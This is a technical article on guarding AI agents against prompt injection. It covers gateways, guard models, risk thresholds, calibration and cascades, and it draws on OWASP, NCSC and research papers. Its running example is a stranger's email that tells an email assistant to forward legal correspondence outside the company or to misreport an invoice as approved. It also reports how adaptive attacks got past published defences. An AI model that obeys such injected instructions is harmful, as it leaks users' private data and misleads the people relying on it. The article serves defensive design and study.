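# Sending suspicious agent requests to a guard model: risk thresholds, asynchronous prompt-injection checks, latency and step-up approval

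## Prompt injection, gateways and guard models

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it act, for example by reading a mailbox, querying a database, running a command or sending a message. Prompt injection is text that gets a language model to follow an attacker's instructions. Many organisations now place a gateway between their agents and the agents' tools. The gateway is software that can inspect, hold, change or refuse whatever passes through it. It can run quick checks on all traffic and send only suspicious or consequential requests and actions to a guard model, a separate, slower language model that judges whether they are safe.

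Suppose a manager asks her email assistant to summarise the morning's messages. The assistant responds with a tool call, a proposed action that names a tool and its arguments, in this case the mail-reading tool and a time range. The mail server returns the messages. This tool result goes into the agent's context, the text from which the model works out its next step. One message, from a stranger, contains some ordinary sentences about an invoice, along with instructions for the assistant to find recent correspondence with the legal department and forward it to an outside address. If the model follows these instructions, its next output is a call to the mail-sending tool, with the stranger's address as the recipient and private messages in the body. No mail has left the company at that point, because a tool call is only a proposal until other software executes it. A gateway is useful because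 of this gap between proposal and execution.

The stranger's email is an indirect prompt injection because it arrived in content that the agent read. In a direct injection, the attacker types to the assistant. *Input threats*, a chapter in an AI security guide from the non-profit Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), adds variants that matter for agents. Injected text can be stored in a shared document or database and resurface in a later session, and an agent with few privileges can pass the attacker's request to an agent with more. OWASP emphasizes hijacked actions for agents, whereas the usual worry with chatbots was offensive or forbidden text.

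*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written in December 2025 by David C, the UK National Cyber Security Centre's technical director for platforms research, explains why the model can't simply tell the stranger's instructions from the manager's. In SQL injection, an older attack, text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Developers can fix the underlying flaw with parameterised queries, which enforce the database engine's distinction between commands and data. A language model has no such distinction to enforce, because it predicts the next token from all the text so far, whoever wrote it. David C therefore prefers to call the model an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning a component that someone without its privileges can persuade to use them. The designer of the email assistant should therefore assume that, at worst, the stranger could do anything the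 assistant's mail tools allow.

### Where a gateway can look

*Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Podala Narasimha, 2026) describes a reference architecture that uses a gateway to control agents operating Kubernetes, a system for running software across clusters of machines. The agent has no network route to the cluster's control interface and can reach only its model provider on the internet. All its actions on the cluster go through the gateway to separate tool servers, which hold the credentials.

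The gateway has five jobs in this design. It authenticates the agent and the user behind it. It authorises each call based on its arguments as well as the tool's name, because a routine command to scale a service causes an outage if the number is zero. It admits only approved tool servers and quarantines any server whose tool descriptions change after approval, because an attacker can plant instructions in those descriptions for the agent to read. It treats every tool result as untrusted. It also logs calls and limits their rate. To decide whether to allow a call, the gateway sends details of the agent, user, tool, arguments and session to a policy engine, a program that applies written rules. The example policy allows log queries automatically, requires a person's approval for production restarts, and rejects scaling to zero.

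This architecture has no guard model, though the decision request is an obvious place to attach one. The paper, by a single independent author, Podala Narasimha, reports no measurements, so it is good evidence of how the parts fit together but no evidence of how well they stop attacks. Its requirement that the agent have no way around the gateway applies to any gateway. For example, an email assistant that holds its own mail password can send mail without going through the gateway.

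Given that, the gateway in the email case has three chances to inspect.

It can inspect the user's input. In this example, the input is a harmless request for a summary, and no detector will find the attack there because it hasn't arrived yet. A check at this point is meant to catch direct injection, but it can miss attacks spread across several messages if it examines each one separately. OWASP warns that an attacker can gradually weaken a model's restrictions over many turns. The manager's request is still worth keeping because it is the best evidence of what she wanted, and a later check will need it.

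The gateway can next check for an attack when the mail server returns the messages, before the agent reads them. It now has the stranger's text and a record that it came from outside. It can strip markup that attackers use to hide instructions, cap the length, and label the origin so that the agent's software presents the message as quoted material. OWASP recommends checking at the point of retrieval, partly because the check can then concentrate on untrusted sources. But the gateway can't yet tell what the text will lead the agent to do. "Please forward this to accounts" is an attack in some emails and a routine request in most. Support tickets are harder to classify because they consist largely of instructions, and OWASP notes that detectors may need extra training for such data.

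Last, the gateway can inspect the proposed call to the mail-sending tool. At that point it has the recipient, the body, and the identities of the agent and the user. The stranger's wording matters much less here, because the recipient field has to contain an address however he phrased the request. According to OWASP, detection at this level, on actual tool calls and their effects, is often the most reliable when the confidentiality and integrity of actions are at stake.

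But a tool call doesn't include the reason it was made. If the manager had asked the assistant to forward the same correspondence to an outside lawyer, the call would look much the same. To tell the two apart, the gateway needs her original request and some record of where the address came from. Blocking the call also leaves the stranger's text in the agent's context, so the agent may try again in another form. Some attacks can also do damage without a suspicious tool call. If the email had told the assistant to report that an invoice was already approved, the assistant could have written a false summary and the manager could have paid. Podala Narasimha lists misleading summaries of this kind among the risks that his architecture leaves open.

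### Rules, classifiers and language models as judges

Three kinds of detector can inspect a text, and they differ mainly in how much of its meaning they can take into account.

Rules use the fewest resources. A rule may look for known attack phrases, or it may test a fact, such as whether a recipient's address lies outside the company. Factual tests are exact, but attackers can always get around a phrase list by rewording, so David C warns against relying on such lists. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (Munirathinam, 2026) reports that phrase rules are fast and highly precise on known wording but miss paraphrases and attacks in other languages. Munirathinam was testing his own open-source tool, which gives some weight to his unflattering result. Its rules caught about 92 percent of attacks that openly told the model to disregard its orders but only 35 to 45 percent of subtler indirect ones.

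A small encoder classifier uses a compact language model, the encoder, to turn a text into a list of numbers. The classifier, trained on labelled examples of attacks and harmless text, then converts those numbers into a score. Classifiers handle paraphrase better than rules do, but they also raise false alarms on harmless text that resembles an attack, such as a question about prompt injection. Le, Goh and Tang (2026) point out in *Prompt Attack Detection with LLM-as-a-Judge and Mixture-of-Models* that compressing an input of any length into one fixed-length list of numbers loses information, which weakens detection most when the malicious intent is spread over several turns of a conversation.

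The third family, guard models, consists of language models used as judges. Some are specialised safety models trained to output a label such as "safe" or "unsafe", and others are general-purpose models given a careful prompt. Le and colleagues at Singapore's government technology agency built a judge from a general-purpose model for public-service chatbots. They prompt the judge to set aside any fictional or academic framing, identify the user's actual request, draft a verdict, and criticise the draft before giving a final verdict. Such a judge can use context that a phrase list cannot represent.

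The judge is slower than an encoder classifier because it has to generate its reasoning as text. In tests by Le and colleagues, it took more than thirty times as long. OWASP recommends language-model detectors for high-risk situations, but lists their drawbacks as delay, computing cost, possible licence fees and the security problem of sending private prompts to an outside service. An agent can make dozens of tool calls in one task, each with a result to read, so using a judge on every item would multiply all of these problems. A guard model is also a language model reading untrusted text, so it has the same weakness that David C describes.

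A first-pass detector, either a set of rules or a small classifier, runs on most traffic. The gateway calculates a risk score from the detector's output and other signals that need little computation, then uses the score to decide what happens next. Sending an item to the guard model is called dispatch, and the dispatch rate is the share of items sent.

A detector's miss rate, or false-negative rate, is the share of attacks or dangerous actions that it lets through. Its false-positive rate is the share of legitimate items that it flags. Suppose 10,000 emails reach the company's assistants in a day, ten of them carrying injections, and the first-pass detector has a miss rate of 20 percent and a false-positive rate of 1 percent. It catches eight injections and misses two, and it also flags about 100 of the 9,990 harmless emails. If the gateway sends everything flagged to the guard model, that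 model receives about 108 emails, a dispatch rate of roughly 1.1 percent, with about 93 percent of them harmless.

The guard model then sorts those 108. If it misses one of the eight real attacks among them, three of the ten attacks get through. A better guard model could reduce that to two but no lower, because the two attacks that the first-pass detector missed never reach it. Designers tend to compare guard models by their own accuracy, but in this arrangement the first-pass detector's misses limit how far a better guard model can reduce the system's errors.

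With an inline check, the request waits for the guard model's verdict. With an asynchronous check, the agent continues while the check runs, or has already acted by then. If the guard model is overloaded or has crashed and returns no verdict, a gateway that lets the request proceed fails open, and one that stops it fails closed. For some actions an automated verdict isn't enough, so the gateway requires a step-up, meaning a person's approval or stronger authentication before that particular action proceeds.

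### Detection and confinement

The defences described so far make the stranger's email less likely to succeed, but they can't rule it out. David C tells security teams to treat prompt injection as a residual risk that no product or appliance can fully remove, and to be wary of vendors who claim to "stop" it. OWASP writes that "prompt injection is not solvable at the model layer alone" under current architectures. Munirathinam cites a 2025 evaluation in which Zhan and colleagues adapted their attacks to eight published defences and got past every one more than half the time. A detector's score on a fixed set of examples is therefore a poor predictor of how well it will work against an attacker who has studied it.

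OWASP takes the same view in its August 2026 ranking of risks for language-model applications. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, OWASP ranks prompt injection first for the third year running. It advises designers to assume that attackers will eventually get past the model's instruction boundary, and to limit what the model may do and what its outputs may reach. The ranking rests on practitioners' judgement, and prompt injection wouldn't make the top ten by recorded incidents alone. OWASP attributes this to the effort that teams already spend on fighting it. That may be right, but the count would also be low if attackers simply preferred easier routes, and the advice holds in either case. Excessive agency, the risk of giving an agent more tools, permissions or autonomy than it needs, rose from sixth place to third.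 In the OWASP GenAI Security Project (2026) announcement of the new edition, Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity says this is the item on which expert opinion and the incident data agree most clearly.

Confinement limits what a fooled agent can do, and it works even if nobody recognises the attack. One form is sandboxing, which means running the agent's code in an isolated environment. In Podala Narasimha's design, the sandbox holds no credentials and cannot reach the network. The other main form is restricting the agent's permissions. OWASP describes several levels of restriction, which differ in how well they protect against the email attack. Limiting the assistant to the manager's own access rights does not help, because those rights include access to the mail the stranger wants. Limiting it to the rights its task requires is far stronger. The assistant needs to read mail to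 summarise it, but does not need to send any, so the forwarding call fails even if the email has fooled the model. A stricter design splits the assistant in two and gives no rights to the part that reads strangers' messages.

Confinement is not enough when an agent's job requires a dangerous combination of capabilities. Under Meta's "Agents Rule of Two", which OWASP adopts, an agent session should have at most two of three properties: it processes untrustworthy input, has access to private data or sensitive systems, and can change things or communicate with the outside. An assistant that reads and answers incoming mail has all three, so the rule requires human supervision. But OWASP concedes that people who approve a stream of mostly harmless actions soon stop looking closely. A written policy also can't determine whether a permitted action is wise, so if the assistant may write to outside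 addresses, some harmful messages will comply with the policy.

These are the cases in which a guard model is worth using. It checks what the permissions still allow, and the permissions limit the damage when it is wrong. Munirathinam makes a similar distinction between detection, which estimates whether incoming text has compromised the model, and enforcement, which restricts what a compromised model can do. The two are combined at the tool call, and each can also inform the other. OWASP describes a mechanism that tightens an agent's privileges as soon as untrusted data enters its work. In the email case, the gateway could withdraw the mail-sending tool as soon as the assistant opens a stranger's message, and restore it only after a check or with the manager's consent.

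## Deciding which requests and tool calls need inspection

In the example of 10,000 emails, two injections got past the first-pass detector and never reached the guard model. A gateway can catch some of these injections if its risk score depends on more than the wording of a text. A payment to a new account should be inspected even if every email that led to it looks harmless. The gateway first lets through calls that can do no harm. It scores the rest by estimating separately how much damage the call could do and how likely it is that an attacker caused it.

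### Exempting harmless calls

*MAS-Guard* (Kachuee, Htut and colleagues, 2026) describes Oracle's framework for guarding one agent or several cooperating ones. Inside each agent, one checker reads the user's messages, another reads tool results, and a third judges whether a proposed tool call fits what the user wants. All three run on the same language model with different prompts, so using a rule to skip a check saves a model call.

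The third checker skips a batch of calls only if every call goes to a tool whose definition explicitly labels it read-only. If a label is missing or malformed, the check runs. The label has to come from the trusted software that connects the tool to the agent, never from the tool's name or from retrieved text. A tool named "get_report", for example, might also email the report to someone. If the gateway copied labels from the tool servers, a compromised server could supply a false one. Podala Narasimha's precaution of quarantining a server when its tool descriptions change would help here too.

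A call correctly labeled read-only can still do harm. The address requested in a web lookup can carry private data to whoever runs the site, and a file read can bring a password or a stranger's instructions into the agent's context. MAS-Guard partly covers the file-read risk, because its tool-result checker runs even when the call was exempt. The safest calls to exempt are therefore lookups in internal systems, with the results still open to inspection. Exemptions can also come in tiers, as in Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code.

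### What a call could do

For a call that isn't exempt, the gateway needs to check whether it can be undone, whether it sends data outside the organisation, and whether it involves credentials such as passwords or access keys. *Recursive Governance* (2026) covers part of this with a scale of weights: 0.5 for reading internal data, 1.0 for reading from an external service, 2.5 for a reversible change such as saving a draft, and 5.0 for an irreversible one such as a wire transfer.

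The paper uses these weights to rank whole agents, but notes a problem with simply adding them up. An agent with forty internal read-only tools would total 20, four times the weight of a tool that can wire money. The gateway can avoid this problem by scoring a single call by its most serious consequence instead of a sum. *POLAR* (2026) applies the same principle to multi-step plans, giving each plan the reversibility score of its least reversible step, so one irreversible step brings the whole plan to zero. If the email assistant plans to search the mailbox, draft a message and send it, the gateway should rate the plan as it would rate sending.

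For any of this to work, the gateway must read each call's arguments. In *LivePI*, Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban (2026) built a gate for OpenClaw, an agent that can use its owner's files, email, chat accounts and command line. The gate first rewrites each call into a standard form that lists the kind of operation, the file paths, the destinations and any arguments that may contain secrets, then applies rules to those fields. For example, a call to read a private login key starts out as ordinary file access, but the rules move it into the stricter category for secrets because of its path.

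### Evidence of an attack

The most direct evidence is the first-pass detector's output. In *JavelinGuard*, Datta and Rajasekar (2025) tested small classifiers they had built for the security company Javelin, most with around 400 million parameters. These took roughly 16 to 100 milliseconds per input, while the general-purpose model GPT-4o took about 800 to 1,150. On a small set of indirect injections and harmless texts, the version with the best overall results missed 13 percent of 67 attacks and flagged 22 percent of 58 harmless texts. The larger version of Meta's Prompt Guard 2, a widely used small classifier, flagged none of the harmless texts but caught only one attack. GPT-4o, with a short, untuned prompt, missed 90 percent of the attacks. A vendor's comparison of its own product deserves some skepticism, but a gap this wide is a good reason to test a detector on tool results before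 using it on them.

Some gateways can also inspect inputs that the detector didn't flag. Cisco AI Defense documents a gateway, DefenseClaw, that uses text patterns to select inputs for a judge model. An optional setting also sends the judge inputs that match no pattern. This can catch some suspicious inputs that the patterns miss, but it requires more model calls.

Provenance, the record of where text came from, is useful even when the text looks innocent. If the context contains nothing from outside, it can't contain an indirect injection. *STARS* (2026) first scores a call on the apparent intent of the request and the sensitivity of the arguments. It then adds to the score based on context, including whether earlier tool outputs were trustworthy and whether untrusted data is flowing into a risky operation such as running code or sending a message.

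The provenance record has to be accurate, though, so a gateway should base it on the channel and the sender's verified identity rather than on the message's role label. In the tests by Zhao and colleagues, strangers' instructions in group chats succeeded in all 15 cases against each of five models. OpenClaw gave group messages the same role as the owner's messages, while tool results had a separate role. A gateway that relied on that label would have treated the strangers as the owner.

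The last group of signals comes from the session. The OpenClaw gate marks a session as tainted once the agent has accessed sensitive resources, and then requires review before the agent uses a tool that could move data. *STARS* uses "taint" for data from untrusted sources. A designer needs to track both kinds, because data theft through injection usually involves a stranger's text and a secret in the same session. The gate also has a circuit breaker, a rule that blocks all further calls once too many have been blocked in a session. This stops an agent that keeps trying to carry out an injected instruction in new forms, but it also lets a stranger who can trigger enough blocks stop the assistant from working.

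Munirathinam's tracker counts near misses as well as blocks. It keeps a moving average of how often a source's inputs score just below the threshold, and lowers the threshold for that source if the average gets too high. In a test with a threshold of 0.7, ten inputs from one source scored 0.65 and passed. The tracker then blocked an eleventh from that source at 0.63, while an input with the same score from another source still passed.

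### Turning a detector's output into a probability

A detector's output of 0.85 can be read as an 85 percent chance of attack only if the detector is calibrated, meaning that 85 percent of the items with that output are attacks. Calibration on a test set doesn't carry over to traffic with a different share of attacks.

Suppose a test set has 1,000 attacks and 1,000 harmless calls, and the detector scores 85 of the attacks and 15 of the harmless calls between 0.8 and 0.9. In this test set, a call in that band has an 85 percent chance of being an attack. If the detector then screens 10,000 real calls, of which 36 are attacks, the same rates would put about 3 attacks and 149 harmless calls in the band. Only about 2 percent of the calls there are attacks, so the gateway should use a probability of 0.02.

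Published calibration figures usually need this correction. *From Detection to Decision* (2026), for instance, used test data that was 88.2 percent attacks, and it cautions against applying its calibration curves to natural traffic. A team can estimate the right figures by labelling a random sample of its own calls from each band of outputs, including calls that the gateway let through. If it labels 500 calls from the 0.8 to 0.9 band and finds ten attacks, the estimate is 2 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 1.1 to 3.6 percent. The team has to keep sampling because the rate will shift when attackers change their methods.

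Temperature scaling is a common fix for overconfident detectors. It divides the detector's raw score by a constant fitted on labelled data, then converts the result to a probability. In *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026), this cut the expected calibration error of a guard for images and text from 4.3 to 1.5 percent. That error is the average gap between confidence and actual accuracy across bands of predictions with similar confidence, weighted by the number of predictions in each band.

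Dividing every score by the same constant leaves the items in the same order, so it can't help the detector tell attacks from harmless text. *From Detection to Decision* found that Prompt Guard 2 gave the attacks it missed an average attack probability of only 0.0107. Dividing the raw score behind that probability by three would raise it to about 0.18, still well below a threshold of 0.5. To catch such attacks on content alone, the gateway would have to set its threshold so low that it would also send much harmless traffic to the guard model. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) therefore counts wrong verdicts given with over 90 percent confidence separately from average calibration error, and finds that some of the most accurate guard models do badly on both measures.

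An average can also hide whether a detector tends to miss harmful items or flag harmless ones. *Safety-Flag* (2026) tested language models as content moderators. Llama-3.1-8B had a calibration error of 0.030 on harmful items and 0.730 on harmless ones, which it tended to flag wrongly. OLMo-2-7B had the lowest overall error but missed more harmful items than any other model. Some models don't produce a usable range of scores. In *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?*, a guard that reasoned before answering put 99.8 percent of its scores at zero or one, so a threshold had almost no intermediate scores to separate.

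### Keeping consequence and likelihood apart

Adding all the risks into one score can let an unsafe tool call through. *SciTrace* (2026), a safety system for scientific agents, adds 0.4 if the request is harmful, 0.4 if the combination of tool calls is risky, and up to 0.2 if the individual call is unsafe. It allows anything that scores below 0.4, so a call with the worst possible safety rating goes ahead if the request looks harmless and the combination raises no concern. In the email attack, the manager's request for a summary was harmless, so it would have added nothing to the score.

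Averaging consequence and detector output has a similar problem. Consequence might be scored from 0, for no effect, to 1, for an irreversible loss of money or confidential data. An innocent-looking payment with a consequence of 1.0 and a detector output of 0.03 averages 0.52. A suspicious-looking but minor file read with a consequence of 0.2 and an output of 0.85 averages 0.53. The gateway would treat them alike, but the payment needs someone to confirm that it is wanted, and the file read needs at most a scan of the file's contents.

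The table shows scores for both, along with a calendar lookup and the forwarding call from the email attack. The numbers are illustrative. The estimated chance of attack is the share of attacks among past calls with similar detector outputs, provenance and session history.

| Proposed call | Consequence | Detector output | Outside text in context | Earlier blocks | Estimated chance of attack | What the gateway does |
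|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up Tuesday's appointments | 0 | Not run | No | 0 | Not estimated | Exempts the call |
| Read a file of sample phishing emails for staff training | 0.2 | 0.85 | No | 0 | 0.005 | Allows the call, then scans the file before the agent reads it |
| Pay an invoice to a new account | 1.0 | 0.03 | Yes | 0 | 0.001 | Sends the call to the guard model, then asks the manager |
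| Forward legal correspondence to an outside address | 1.0 | 0.85 | Yes | 1 | 0.30 | Holds the call for the guard model |

The file read and the forwarding call have the same detector output, but their estimated chances of being an attack differ by a factor of sixty because their provenance and session history differ. The payment has the lowest estimated chance of the three but gets the most scrutiny because an error would be so expensive.

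*AgentTrust* (2026) also keeps its outputs separate. For each action it returns a risk level from "none" to "critical", a confidence figure and a verdict, so a policy can treat a critical action differently from a minor one even when the confidence is the same. Each rule in the OpenClaw gate can return allow, review or block, and the gate applies the strictest result instead of adding scores together. The detector's score has a lower threshold for review and a higher one for blocking, and DefenseClaw also has separate thresholds for alerts and blocks. Applying the strictest result means that a sign of safety can never cancel a sign of danger. But adding rules can only increase the number of interruptions, so designers need to monitor the total.

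Weighted sums are reasonable when all the terms measure roughly the same thing. *CARE* (2026) adds up four signals about a shell command and uses two thresholds to allow it, warn about it or deny it. The paper describes the result as an auditable risk heuristic, not a learned probability, so a gateway should not multiply the score by a financial loss as if it were a probability.

### What published gates have achieved

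Zhao and colleagues tested their gate on 169 attacks delivered through chat, email, documents and code repositories, running the agent on a real server with test accounts. With GPT-5.3-Codex as the agent's model, 27.2 percent of the attacks succeeded without the defence and none with it. In 123 ordinary tasks, the gate sent 8 of 899 tool calls for review and blocked one.

The zero is limited evidence because the researchers added seven custom rules for the resources their attacks targeted, such as cryptocurrency wallets, firewall settings and email, and ran the defended test with only one model. They also counted an attack as stopped if the gate sent it to a person, which assumes the person would refuse. The 1 percent interruption rate depends on the workload, because the custom rules didn't cover many of the tools in the ordinary tasks. One of those rules requires review for reading, searching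 or sending email, so it would interrupt an email assistant constantly.

Kachuee and colleagues tested MAS-Guard more widely, on six benchmarks with GPT-5.6-Terra as the agent's model. It reduced the share of successful attacks from 27.1 to 4.8 percent while keeping success on ordinary tasks within the researchers' allowed margin. The three checkers inside the agents reduced the share to 7.8 percent by themselves. Here too, the test withheld any call that needed confirmation instead of simulating a user who might approve it. The researchers switched whole layers on and off but not the read-only exemption, so the results don't show how many model calls the exemption saved or whether it let any attacks through.

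Munirathinam's tool, prompt-shield, intercepts each tool result before the agent reads it, runs several detectors on it, and classifies whatever they find as one of nine families of attack. Depending on the family or the tool, it then blocks the result, flags it, or quotes it in a structure that marks it as data. A support desk could, for example, flag instructions in tickets but block attempts to extract credentials.

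He doesn't measure this gate separately, and the nearest figures are for its detectors. The rules alone flagged 85.2 percent of 2,108 malicious tool responses from the public benchmark InjecAgent. A harder test used 50 business documents generated from templates, with the injections reworded to match the surrounding prose. The rules and two other detectors caught 22 of 30 attacks and flagged 2 of 20 clean documents. They caught all 18 attacks that involved data theft, tool abuse or a change of the agent's role, but only one of six that asked for the agent's hidden instructions.

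### Where risk scores go wrong

The most familiar fault is flagging harmless text because it contains certain keywords. NotInject is a set of 339 harmless prompts that contain words common in attacks. On NotInject and another harmless set, Datta and Rajasekar measured an average false-positive rate of 98 percent for the original Prompt Guard and 5 percent for their best classifier. Better matching can increase false alarms. When Munirathinam added a detector that recognises synonyms of attack phrases, his tool caught 14 of 60 attacks in one public set, up from 1, but its false alarms on NotInject rose from 3 to 13. Operators can suppress known false alarms, and DefenseClaw has a file of suppressions, some specific to one tool. Each suppression also creates a gap in detection, so it should be as narrow as the false alarm allows.

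A classifier has a maximum input length, and if the software silently cuts off the rest, an injection near the end of a long email thread never gets a score. The OpenClaw gate samples the beginning, middle and end of long tool results, which is better than reading only the start but can still miss an injection between the samples. Datta and Rajasekar suggest splitting the text into segments and scoring each one. The segments should overlap, because an instruction that crosses a boundary may otherwise look harmless in both halves. Splitting also makes a false alarm more likely for each document. If a detector wrongly flags 1 percent of segments and the errors are independent, a harmless document with twenty segments has an 18 percent chance of at least one flag. The detector therefore needs to be recalibrated for whole documents.

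Cutting the conversation history can do similar damage. The MAS-Guard checkers keep at most the latest 16 messages, so in a long task they may judge a call without seeing the user's original request. Short inputs can also be a problem. One of Munirathinam's detectors, which looks for changes in writing style, returns nothing for texts under 100 tokens, while the typical InjecAgent tool response has about 20. The gateway should record a missing score as missing, because recording it as zero would make a text that no detector could assess look safe.

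Finally, a gateway can score a tool's name and ignore its arguments. A language model can make the same mistake if its prompt leaves out the arguments. MAS-Guard leaves the current call's arguments out of the fields that describe the call to its third checker. Kachuee and colleagues state that this checker judges whether the action fits the user's intent, not whether the destination is authorised. Other layers of their framework can restrict recipients. Without such a layer, if the manager asked the assistant to email a contract to her lawyer and an injection replaced the lawyer's address, the proposed action would still be "send an email", as she had asked. A simple rule could catch the substitution by checking whether the address appears in her request or her contacts, or only in the stranger's message.

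## Setting the risk score that triggers the guard model

For every call that isn't exempt, the gateway now has estimates of the chance of attack and of the damage the call could do. If the risk score is the estimated chance of attack, the gateway needs two thresholds. It allows calls that score below the lower one, stops calls above the upper one, and sends those in between to the guard model.

### Deriving the two thresholds

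The thresholds come from comparing the average cost of each choice. Let p be the probability that a call is an attack, M the cost of missing an attack, and F the cost of stopping a legitimate call. A guard call costs g, which covers the price of running the model and the value of the time spent waiting. The guard model catches a share r of attacks and wrongly flags a share f of legitimate calls, and the gateway stops whatever it flags. Assume for now that stopping an attack does no harm.

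| Choice | Average cost |
|---|---|
| Allow the call | pM |
| Stop the call | (1 − p)F |
| Send it to the guard model | g + p(1 − r)M + (1 − p)fF |

Sending a call to the guard model always incurs a loss of g. If the call is an attack, the guard model misses it with probability 1 − r, which adds a loss of M. If the call is legitimate, the guard model wrongly flags it with probability f, which adds a loss of F.

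Dispatching is cheaper than allowing when g + p(1 − r)M + (1 − p)fF is less than pM. Subtracting p(1 − r)M from both sides leaves g + (1 − p)fF < prM, and collecting the terms in p gives the lower threshold:

p > (g + fF) / (rM + fF)

Dispatching is cheaper than stopping when the same cost is less than (1 − p)F. That simplifies to g + p(1 − r)M < (1 − p)(1 − f)F, which gives the upper threshold:

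p < ((1 − f)F − g) / ((1 − f)F + (1 − r)M)

Suppose stopping a legitimate call costs $5 of someone's time and a guard call costs 5 cents. Suppose also that the guard model catches 90 percent of attacks and wrongly flags 2 percent of legitimate calls. The thresholds then depend on the cost of a missed attack.

| Cost of a missed attack | Allow below | Send to the guard model | Stop above |
|---|---|---|---|
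| $10 | 1.6% | 1.6% to 82% | 82% |
| $1,000 | 0.017% | 0.017% to 4.6% | 4.6% |

The invoice payment in the earlier table had an estimated 0.1 percent chance of being an attack. If a fraudulent payment would cost $1,000, allowing the call costs $1.00 on average, stopping it costs about $5.00, and sending it to the guard model costs about 25 cents. The file of sample phishing emails had a 0.5 percent chance, but with only $10 at stake, that is below the lower threshold, so the gateway should allow the call.

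### Why the possible damage moves both thresholds

Checking a legitimate call costs about 15 cents on average, with 5 cents for the guard call and 10 cents for occasional false alarms. This cost stays the same however dangerous the action is, but the benefit of catching an attack grows with M, the cost of missing one. When M is $1,000, checking is worthwhile even if only one call in 6,000 is an attack.

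The upper threshold falls as M, the cost of a missed attack, rises, because the guard model misses some attacks. Suppose a call has a 10 percent chance of being an attack. The guard model would miss an attack in one of every 100 such calls. If M is $1,000, those misses cost an average of $10 per call, while stopping the call costs $4.50, so the gateway should stop it. If M is $10, the misses cost 10 cents per call, so the gateway should use the guard model.

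Running the guard model is only worthwhile if its verdict could change what the gateway does. Without a guard model, the gateway should stop any call whose chance of attack is above F/(M + F), which is 0.5 percent when M is $1,000. If a call starts with a 4.6 percent chance of attack, a safe verdict from the guard model lowers that to about 0.49 percent, just under the threshold. If the chance starts any higher, the gateway should stop the call even after a safe verdict, so there is no reason to run the guard model.

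This changes one decision in the earlier table. The call to forward legal correspondence had a 30 percent chance of being an attack, and the gateway held it for the guard model. With the costs used here, the gateway should stop it outright. Sending it to the guard model would be better only if stopping a legitimate message of that kind cost more than about $44, which is plausible if a court deadline depends on it. Designers who use one value of F for every action will therefore stop some urgent calls that the guard model should check.

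The formulas also help a team decide how to improve its guard model. If the catch rate rises from 90 to 99 percent, the upper threshold for a $1,000 loss rises from 4.6 to about 33 percent, while the lower one hardly changes. A higher catch rate helps most with calls that already look suspicious. To make routine checking of innocent-looking calls cheaper, the team needs a lower price per check or fewer false alarms.

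The band disappears if a guard call costs more than (r − f) × MF/(M + F). For a $10 loss, that limit is $2.93. If a guard call costs 5 cents, the band disappears when a missed attack would cost less than about 6 cents, which gives a rough test for exempting an agent's call from the guard. A guard model that flags harmless calls as often as attacks is never worth calling, even if it is free.

### Chow's reject option

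The idea of accepting a penalty to avoid a doubtful decision comes from early work on machines that read printed characters. Chow (1957) gave separate weights to wrong readings, correct readings and rejections, in which the machine leaves a character unidentified. The best system has the lowest average weight. *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers* credits Chow's 1970 paper with the cost-based model that researchers still use.

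The simplest version assumes that a rejection has a fixed cost and causes no further errors. *From Detection to Decision* argues that this doesn't fit security, where a miss and a false alarm have different costs and the reviewer also makes mistakes. With an infallible guard model at 5 cents per call, the band for a $1,000 loss would run from 0.005 to 99 percent, compared with 0.017 to 4.6 percent in the calculation above. People who approve calls also make mistakes, so the calculation should include their errors too.

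Chow's rule also needs accurate probabilities. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that the rule does not give the best trade-off between errors and rejections when the estimated probabilities are wrong, and proposes separate thresholds for different classes. Calibration can correct part of the error, but very low thresholds are hard to check. To show with 95 percent confidence that fewer than 0.017 percent of the calls in a group are attacks, a team would have to label about 18,000 of them and find no attacks. Few teams will do that for each kind of dangerous action. When a missed attack would be very damaging, it is usually more sensible to send every call of that kind to the guard model than to rely on an estimate that the check can be skipped.

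### Why rare attacks favour a cascade

In a cascade, checks that use little compute select the inputs for checks that use more. Suppose an organisation's agents read 100,000 tool results in a week, and ten contain injections. The first-pass detector catches 95 percent of injections and wrongly flags 5 percent of harmless results, so it sends the guard model an average of 9.5 injections and about 5,000 harmless results. The guard model in this example catches 90 percent of injections and wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless results.

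| | First pass, then guard model | Guard model on everything |
|---|---|---|
| Guard calls | 5,009 | 100,000 |
| Injections caught, on average | 8.55 | 9 |
| False alarms | 50 | 1,000 |
| Share of alarms that are real | 15% | 0.9% |

Compared with sending every request to the guard model, the cascade catches slightly fewer injections but makes one-twentieth of the guard calls and raises one-twentieth of the false alarms. At 5 cents per guard call and $5 per false alarm, it saves about $9,500 a week. It misses 0.45 more injections a week, so sending every request to the guard model is worthwhile only if a missed injection costs more than about $21,000.

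Harmless results outnumber injections by almost 10,000 to one, so if a guard model checks everything and wrongly flags only 1 percent of harmless results, fewer than one in a hundred of its alarms is real. Overlooking this effect is called the base-rate fallacy. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), Axelsson calculated it for software that detects network break-ins. His example was a small site that logs a million records a day and suffers two attempted intrusions, each affecting ten records. Even if the detector caught every intrusion, its false-alarm rate would have to be about one in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. At one in 1,000, only about 2 percent would be real.

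Lowering the detection rate from 100 to 70 percent, with false alarms at one in 100,000, only reduced the share of alarms that were real from 66 to 58 percent. Axelsson concluded that the false-alarm rate was what limited these systems, since a security officer would soon learn to ignore the alarms. He had no experiments on security staff and relied on studies of people who run power stations and other industrial plants. Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, finds that the problem persists and that researchers still lack a clear idea of how low the false-alarm rate must be.

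A guard model isn't subject to alarm fatigue, so the first pass can raise thousands of false alarms, more than any person could review. *Rapid Object Detection Using a Boosted Cascade of Simple Features* (Viola and Jones, 2001) used the same division of labour to find faces in photographs, where most of the image is background. Its cascade quickly discards background and spends more computation on regions that might contain a face, and it ran at 15 frames per second.

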